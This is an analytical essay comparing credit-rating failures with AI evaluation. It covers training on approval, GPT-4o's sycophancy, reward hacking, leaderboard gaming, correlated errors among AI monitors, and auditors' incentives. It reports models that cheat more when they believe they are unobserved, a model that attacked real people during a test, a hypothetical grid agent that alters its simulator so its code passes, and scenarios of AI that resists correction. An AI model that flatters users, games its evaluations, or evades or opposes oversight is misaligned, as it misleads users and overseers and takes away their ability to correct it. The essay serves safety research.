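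So far the pressure has not produced a lenient rating. In June, KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reported that KBRA did this without figures for free cash flow and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The three big agencies' ratings will matter more. Anthropic's credit line drops some of its guarantees and restrictions, subject to conditions, if at least two of the three award an investment grade, so a private contract is again using ratings as a threshold. By 23 November none of the three had published a rating, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported that managers of large bond funds expected one in the BB range. If they are right, the agencies will have denied an investment grade to some of the most valuable clients they could hope to win.

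## 2019 to 2026: where AI judged by approval resembles the ratings case

AI systems receive grades too, and developers mostly keep the versions that score well. To train a chatbot, a developer commonly asks people to choose the better of two answers, many thousands of times. The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. Some developers use AI judges or automatic tests for part of this work. With any of these methods, the chatbot learns to produce more of whatever earned approval.

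The ratings case is meant to support an argument about flaws that judges cannot see. Suppose people asking about a rash tend to prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, even when the confident answer is wrong. Training on their preferences will then make the chatbot more confident, and its answers will look better than they are, although neither the developer nor the chatbot intended to mislead anyone. Mistakes that most raters share, like this one, matter much more than random slips, which mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, just as the bad luck of individual bonds averages out in a large pool.

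An overconfident chatbot can cause large-scale harm only if people rely on evaluators' approval instead of their own checks, and if the hidden faults are common enough to cause trouble in many places at once. AAA ratings met both conditions by 2007.

### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this might happen. In the first part of the essay, AI makes people far better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher profits, but doesn't help them as much to get what those measures stand for. As the gap between the two grows, people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second part, AI systems seek influence and end up in conflict with humans, which is much closer to scheming.

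Replying to readers, Christiano gave an example of the first kind of failure. Developers could train a system to do whatever it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. It would probably avoid killing anyone, since that would look terrible on video. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. Many mortgage pools looked fine in 2005 for a simpler reason, which was that borrowers had repaid bad loans by refinancing.

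The researcher Carl Shulman raised two objections. A system rewarded for good-looking videos might tamper with the camera, which would be a more overt failure. And people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, so a long, quiet decline seemed unlikely. Christiano answered that most ways of corrupting a sensor would leave hints that a weaker AI could catch, at least until quite late. He also said that people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His scenario describes how things would probably fail if they did fail.

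### Earlier comparisons with rating agencies

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, brought the rating agencies into the discussion. They proposed that governments set safety targets for AI and license private regulators to meet them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. Rating agencies had worked under a somewhat similar arrangement and failed, so Clark and Hadfield treated them as a cautionary tale and drew three lessons:

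- Governments must supervise private regulators closely, or the regulators may compete by lowering their standards.
- Governments must protect competition, by limiting market share if necessary, because a market that a few firms dominate is easier for the industry to capture.
- A threat to remove a bad regulator's licence must be believable. It was not believable for the rating agencies, because too many rules and contracts depended on their grades.

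The advice to protect competition fits the ratings evidence least well, since Moody's and S&P rated companies more generously as Fitch grew. Competition among private regulators would be safe only if close supervision came first. Clark and Hadfield also write that a congressional inquiry put the blame for the collapse squarely on the agencies. The inquiry commission did call the agencies essential to the collapse, but it also blamed lenders, banks and public regulators.

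More recent writers have also used the comparison, but mostly to discuss who should pay AI evaluators. The parallels with training and with the mistakes that AI models share go beyond what these writers argue, and they hold only if the mechanisms in the two cases match.

### Training on approval

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described in unusual detail a training failure that made a model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward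 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the update's release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update. The testers' unease was soft information, the kind that many subprime lenders stopped collecting. OpenAI collected it but gave more weight to the quantitative results.

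OpenAI's chatbot became sycophantic through the same mechanism that lowered the quality of subprime lending. Lenders made more of the loans that sold, and a reward based on thumbs-up ratings strengthens whatever users like, including flattery. The comparison with bankers who swapped loans to reach a grade is weaker, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have been aiming for a sycophantic chatbot. This is also only one episode, known mostly from the company's own account, and users spotted the fault within days.

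### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that designers can reduce reward hacking but never eliminate it. The paper adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers with several duties neglect the ones that are hard to measure.

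The main result assumes that an output's quality has several dimensions (N), that the evaluation covers only some of them (K < N), that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the system has a limited budget of effort, such as computing time, to divide among the dimensions.

The designer gives each dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each dimension it covers with a weight rᵢ. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour in place of the designer's real goal. The system then acts as if its weights were:

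covered dimensions: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

uncovered dimensions: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Uncovered dimensions always lose part of their weight, so they generally get less effort than the designer would choose. This holds even if the system does not intend it or literally maximise anything, as long as its behaviour fits the formula.

Suppose a chatbot divides 100 units of effort between clarity, which raters can judge, and accuracy, which they cannot. The designer values the two equally, and the evaluation rewards clarity as much as the designer would. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is 50 units each. The table compares other cases with this one.

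| λ | Effort on clarity | Effort on accuracy | Change in measured quality | Change in real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 | 39 | +10% | −0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | +26% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | +41% | −23% |

In every row the answers score better but are worth less. The loss is trivial when λ is 0.2 and serious when it is 0.9, so a proof that some distortion must exist does little to show whether it matters. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a covered dimension can also improve an uncovered one, which would reduce the loss. Their result no longer holds if the evaluation covers everything, though they think this is unrealistic for general-purpose AI.

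Wang and Huang also use the model to explain sycophancy. If raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the evaluation will reward pleasing answers more than the designer would, and the system will overdo them. This explanation fits the GPT-4o episode well, although they did not test it experimentally. They are too strict in saying that a system overdoes a covered dimension only when the evaluation over-rewards it. In the table, the evaluation gives clarity the correct weight, and the chatbot still overdoes it because nothing rewards accuracy.

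A fifth assumption extends the argument to AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. A tool can fail on its own or in combination with another. With T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs that interact in ways that matter. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer that can run five tests per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050.

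A single judge scoring the whole job at once would cause no distortion if it saw everything and weighed it as the designer does. But real judges miss things, as the mortgage models did when lenders stopped interviewing borrowers. Wang and Huang object instead that a single score covers only one dimension, which is a weak argument because one score can reflect many qualities.

The basic mechanism applies to both lenders and AI systems, since Holmström and Milgrom originally wrote about human workers. Wang and Huang's last idea is an unproved conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system might gain more by making its evaluation less effective than by improving its work. Bankers did something similar when they pressed rating agencies to remove inquisitive analysts, but so far this is only an analogy.

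Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar premise through a different argument. They argue that a developer can never fully express what it wants as a training objective, and that training never fully achieves that objective. They also say nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will turn this gap into a serious failure, so developers need to limit optimisation. In their view, strong enough optimisation would eventually lead capable systems to resist correction. The ratings case gives some support to their concern about the gap, but none to their prediction that systems would resist correction.

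### A simulation without cheats

Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Each benchmark had its own weights for six abilities, including coding, reasoning and safety. The developers could not see the exact weights, but learned about them by comparing the scores they expected with the scores they got. Bankers could learn about a rating model in much the same way.

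Scores diverged from customers' satisfaction even though the simulation contained no strategy for cheating. This happened when the benchmarks rewarded different abilities from those customers valued and developers found that work on the benchmarks raised scores faster. Keeping test questions and weights secret narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues built the mismatch between benchmarks and customers into the simulation, so it shows how blind selection could create such a gap but not how large the gap is in the real market.

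### The best of many private tests

A developer can also improve its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a small group of developers, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test models privately and publish only their preferred version's score. The paper counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Arena's users enjoyed trying unreleased models, but he was surprised by the scale of the testing.

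The arithmetic of rating shopping is the same whether three agencies grade one pool or one website grades three versions of a model. Suppose a model's true score is one standard deviation of the measurement error below a target, and the developer submits several equally good versions with independent errors.

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one reaches the target | Average boost to the best score, in standard deviations |
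|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | none |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 27 | 99% | 2.0 |

Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best is partly ordinary product development. To separate luck from quality, Singh and colleagues entered their own models on the live site and found that submitting several versions could give an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical. In their simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. Dave and colleagues cite the same study for a smaller effect of about 50 points from 20 versions, or a win rate of about 57%. The benefit depends heavily on how much the versions' scores vary.

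Rating shopping and private testing share a statistical mechanism, so requiring disclosure of every result should help with both. If a developer had to publish every score, readers could discount the best one. The consequences are only loosely similar, because a AAA rating let banks hold less capital against a bond, while a high place on Arena mainly brings attention and customers.

### When different models make the same mistake

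A second opinion helps little if the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, as happened with ratings of CDOs. The same problem could arise when developers use AI models to grade, monitor or correct other AI models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs.

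*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A developer that uses such a judge may therefore reward similarity as well as quality.

The earlier formula for two bonds shows how much protection can be lost when two AI monitors tend to miss the same actions. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of those actions. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. Adding the second monitor then removes only 45% of the misses, when the developer may have expected it to remove 90%.

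The 60% figure measures agreement among wrong answers, not how often two models fail together, so it does not imply a correlation of 0.5. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since many models could choose the same tempting wrong option or be marked wrong because of the same mistake in the answer key. Still, where people rely on several models to check one another, the mechanism matches the agencies' shared error. The broader comparison with CDOs is looser, because AI monitoring has no obvious equivalent of tranching.

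### Who pays the AI auditor

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. This could create what Partnoy called a regulatory license, because developers will need an audit whether or not anyone trusts the auditor. California's approach, adopted in September 2026, is less likely to create one because it sets up a system for approving AI verifiers but does not require anyone to use them.

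Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) directly compare AI evaluation with credit ratings in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. AI companies now generally choose their outside evaluators and often pay them, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues blame the inaccurate ratings on shopping between agencies, but this explanation overlooks the error that all the main agencies shared.

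Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models as well as for money, and may soften their findings to keep that access. Having few customers adds to the pressure, because an auditor with five equally large clients loses a fifth of its income if it offends one and that client leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become "rubber stamping", although they compare this with financial auditors before 2008 rather than with rating agencies. Dave and colleagues mention the rating agencies, and simulated an evaluator that took fees from developers and gave paying developers early information about new tests. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly in both of the detailed runs they compared, but these are too few to establish much.

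Researchers have suggested several remedies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants said that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues' *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) studied nine American auditing systems, including one for financial securities, and found that government bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to check. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, though it did not measure which of the nine systems worked best. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor. They suggest that insurers or regulators might pay for audits, but say there is too little evidence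 to recommend a particular arrangement.

Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. Their plan closely resembles the board that Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings, and neither could correct a blind spot that every evaluator shared. One advantage over a system that rewards agencies for their record of defaults is that inspectors would review the quality of an evaluator's work without waiting years for something to go wrong. But inspectors need standards to judge the work by, and Kalkar and colleagues say these do not exist yet.

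The incentive is the same as under "issuer pays", so AI auditing shares this mechanism with credit ratings too, but the evidence that it lowers standards comes mostly from other industries. Several of the people making these proposals also work for organisations that evaluate AI, and might gain from a law requiring audits. In early 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised safety evaluators for the most advanced AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. If the field is still that small in 2028, Illinois may struggle to do without even a bad auditor, and a threat to remove one would be no more believable than it was for Moody's or S&P.

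## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

### Bankers knew what the test was

The bankers who swapped loans to reach a grade understood what they were doing, and whoever removed second mortgages from loan files must have known that the files were false. The ratings case was therefore only partly blind selection, since some of the harm came from people who could see part of it coming. That harm doesn't support the argument that AI could do great harm without bad intent. Much of the case still supports it, including the lenders who gradually stopped interviewing applicants and the low correlations in the CDO models.

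Human understanding also acted as a check. Kolchinsky pressed Moody's to stop rating new CDOs, Raiter fought for better data, and the earlier buyers of BBB bonds sometimes refused a pool. Training on approval has no such check unless a developer adds one. So although the bankers' knowledge makes the case weaker evidence about AI, it gives little reason to think that AI would be safer.

### A bond cannot recognise an exam

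A borrower's ability to repay did not depend on whether S&P was checking, so an examiner with enough time could have interviewed borrowers in 2006 and found out how bad the loans were. An AI model, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. If a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of tests but 3% of real jobs, a developer who runs a million tests will be almost certain that the rate is 1%.

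Current models often remark that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

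A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used a narrower measure, the share of transcripts in which signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

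The evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave better or worse when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative. Given a task that tempted it to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A developer that relied on such a benchmark would think Fable 5.2 more honest than it is.

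Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found the opposite of the pattern in credit ratings. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* examines how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. So a model that misidentifies a test's purpose can fail at something it would have done properly in real use.

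The comparison also breaks down because an AI model that is aware of testing can mistake real people for simulated ones, whereas bankers knew that the borrowers were real. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

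All this makes a model harder to grade than a bond. It also weakens the comparison with credit ratings, because a model that behaved well in order to pass while pursuing a hidden aim would be scheming, which a bond cannot do. The studies above do not establish that any model did this. But if the worst danger comes from models that do, the history of mortgage bonds is little help in understanding it.

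### Mortgages come due

A household either repays its mortgage or defaults, so every wrong grade on a mortgage bond would be exposed within a roughly predictable time. Refinancing delayed that exposure by a few years, long enough for many more bad loans to accumulate. If output doubles every year, a fault that goes unnoticed for three years affects seven times as many items as the first year produced, and one that goes unnoticed for six years affects 63 times as many.

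Errors in some AI work show up much sooner than they do in a mortgage. A broken program crashes the day somebody runs it, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof within hours. But nobody may ever find out whether a legal memo missed the best argument, or whether advice on running a school made the pupils slightly worse off. An evaluator could misjudge this kind of work for decades without any event like the defaults of 2007 to expose the mistake.

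But a fault that nobody discovers cannot start a panic either. The crisis became acute because lenders all learned at about the same time that an AAA rating might mean very little. So the lack of a settling date makes a sudden crash from AI less likely and a slow decline more likely. Christiano's first scenario is a slow decline, and the ratings case is weaker evidence for that kind of harm than for a sudden crash.

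### Debt turned losses into a crisis

The 2008 losses spread because banks had borrowed so heavily, often through overnight loans, that a small fall in prices could ruin them. No comparable mechanism amplifies an error in a chatbot's answer, which usually harms the person who relied on it and perhaps that person's customers.

Something would have to play the part of debt before many small AI errors could become a general crisis. There are a few candidates.

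- **Reuse.** If thousands of companies build on the same AI-written code, one flaw in it becomes a flaw in all their products. This resembles the way banks used the same BBB bond in several CDOs.
- **Automatic reactions.** AI agents that act on one another's output could pass on a mistake before a person has looked at it. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices down steeply within minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss the same day.
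- **A sudden loss of service.** A hospital or a bank that discovers a serious fault in a model may have to stop using it at once. If many organisations depend on the model and have no substitute, they all lose it in the same week, much as banks lost their overnight loans.
- **Actual debt.** Lenders have financed data centres on the strength of a few AI companies' future spending. A fault that drove customers away from those companies could reach lenders through ordinary missed payments.

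The third of these seems closest to what happened in 2008, because a discovery about quality would directly cause a shortage of something firms need every day. But it would require firms to depend on particular models much more than they do when they can switch to a rival in an afternoon. The lack of amplifiers is probably the best reason to doubt that gamed approval of AI would produce anything like 2008 soon. This reason is weaker in the long run, because competition pushes companies to remove the human checks that now slow errors down.

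### The rescuers stood outside

The failing firms most urgently needed money. The Federal Reserve could create dollars regardless of any bond's rating, so it was able to rescue AIG in a day.

Money would not fix a bad AI model. Suppose hospitals had relied for ten years on a model that misread one kind of scan. A central bank could keep the hospitals solvent, but it could not supply correct readings or quickly train radiologists. The hospitals would need people who could still read the scans, or independent systems without the same fault.

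Most fields today have people who can do the work without AI, and officials who don't rely on the same models as the organisations they might have to rescue. For now, this should make it easier to recover from an AI failure than it was to recover from the 2008 crisis. The advantage would shrink if fewer people learned to do the work, or if officials came to rely on the same models.

### Copies spread both errors and repairs

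Re-examining old work takes far less labor with AI than it did at the rating agencies. S&P, short of staff, did not rerun its old subprime ratings until mid-2007. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of old transcripts that it ran after Claude models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A developer can also retrain a model and replace it for every user at once, which was not possible with mortgages that had already been issued.

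However, the search relied partly on Claude to judge Claude. A retest finds a fault only if the new judge can detect it, and models often share mistakes, as the last section described. The problem is worst with copies of one model. Two identical copies given identical inputs miss the same dangerous actions, so the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed. Different instructions, or some randomness in the answers, would help a little.

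The speed of copying is also a problem, because a developer can give millions of people a faulty model in a day, whereas S&P and Moody's took years to fill the market with inaccurate ratings. The fault in OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was easy to detect because users could see the flattery themselves. A hidden fault would spread just as fast, but repair would not begin until someone found it. Retraining also cannot restore a file that an agent has deleted or undo the harm to a patient who has followed bad advice.

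### From a severe crisis to a permanent one

Unlike in a permanent catastrophe, house prices and banks eventually recovered from 2008, though some families never regained what they lost. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) points out that Christiano's first scenario does not involve AI killing everyone, so it would count as an existential catastrophe only if humanity became stuck in a world worse than the one it could have had. The paper describes five ways bad proxies could become locked in, all of which can be compared with the ratings market before 2007.

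| Route | How it works | In the ratings market |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Each company or government does better by using the proxy, even if all would gain by stopping together | Present: an agency that was strict alone lost deals |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems block attempts to restrain them | Uncertain: Congress barred the SEC from regulating rating methods, but it had other reasons |
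| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so sensible people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Present: refinancing kept defaults low |
| Dependency and lost skills | Society cannot function without the systems, and people forget how to replace them | Partly present: rules relied on grades, and careful BBB buyers had left |
| Opposition | The systems themselves hinder attempts to take back control | Absent: bonds cannot resist |

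Clarke thinks the first three routes would mostly delay a correction, while dependency and opposition could make it impossible. Opposition could be undramatic. For example, an AI police service that aimed to reduce the day's complaints might give better protection to people who did not complain. A more general system with longer-term goals could cut funding for research into its replacement, or weaken the people campaigning against it.

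History offers some support. Early farmers probably had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their numbers let them displace their neighbours, and after a few generations they could not easily return to hunting and gathering. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and they later turned to confiscation and war. Clarke calls these precedents far from decisive and suggests that researchers also look for cases where the routes were open but no lock-in followed.

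The ratings market is such a case. At least two of the routes were fully open and a third was partly open, yet the business in CDOs of mortgage bonds collapsed within about a year of the first mass downgrades. Defaults ended it without anyone having to win an argument first. This suggests that incentives and ambiguity can sustain a bad proxy only until its errors cost somebody money.

### Does lock-in require AI that seeks power?

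Clarke's critics reply that dependence would stop people from giving up AI, but not from fixing its faults. People cannot give up electricity, but they can still repair the grid. Similarly, YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to take account of what viewers said they liked. The critics conclude that dependence is not a permanent disaster as long as people can find and fix faults, and that only opposition from power-seeking AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, a scenario close to scheming.

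Supporters of Clarke's argument concede part of this. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah agreed that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Vanessa Kosoy commented that companies and governments would have strong incentives to build general systems that plan far ahead, which would eventually become hostile. Clarke also thought the prospects were better if AI consisted of many limited services.

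The reply is persuasive about incentives and lobbying, but it rests on the assumption that people will stay able to notice faults. That assumption matters because a failure is permanent only if every later attempt to repair it fails. If people have a 5% chance each decade of discovering and replacing a bad proxy, the chance that it lasts a thousand years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the chance of repair starts at 5% and halves every decade, there is about a 90% chance that nobody ever fixes it. Power-seeking AI would be one possible cause of such a decline. A steady loss of skills, combined with statistics that always looked good, might be another, though it is hard to see why the chance would keep falling for centuries with nothing pushing it down.

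*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions more broadly whether Christiano's scenario would get started. It gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who used his new optimisation method to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. The computer chose 500 gallons of vinegar and, after he took vinegar off the list, 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, Dantzig settled for a common-sense diet. The example shows that people have used powerful optimisers before and rejected answers that missed the point. The critique does not present its objections as decisive, and this one works best when the answer is visibly absurd, whereas a AAA rating on a CDO looked sensible to most buyers.

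### Harm from competence

A bad proxy could also lead to catastrophe without a hidden aim, according to a mathematical argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The argument concerns a very capable agent that knows its environment and pursues a fixed proxy, scored on outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid aims for fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, doing more damage than a clumsy agent could.

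They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's real preferences the proxy must contain to be safe:

information needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between an acceptable score and the score from pursuing an arbitrary goal. If those scores are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement would be far larger, because describing one acceptable future for the grid software might take terabytes and a safe plan might have to cover millions of futures.

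Nobody knows the right values for such a system. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that when the agent learns one outcome is bad, it learns nothing about any other outcome. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much. They also accept that a designer can rule out any single failure after identifying it, and they show that an agent with limited abilities can be useful even with a poor proxy. They define "catastrophe" as a result below a chosen threshold, so it need not be permanent.

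The ratings case can neither confirm nor refute this argument. The theorem concerns an agent that is dangerous because it understands its surroundings extremely well, whereas the people who built CDOs were clever in an ordinary way and did so much damage partly because they did not understand what they had built.
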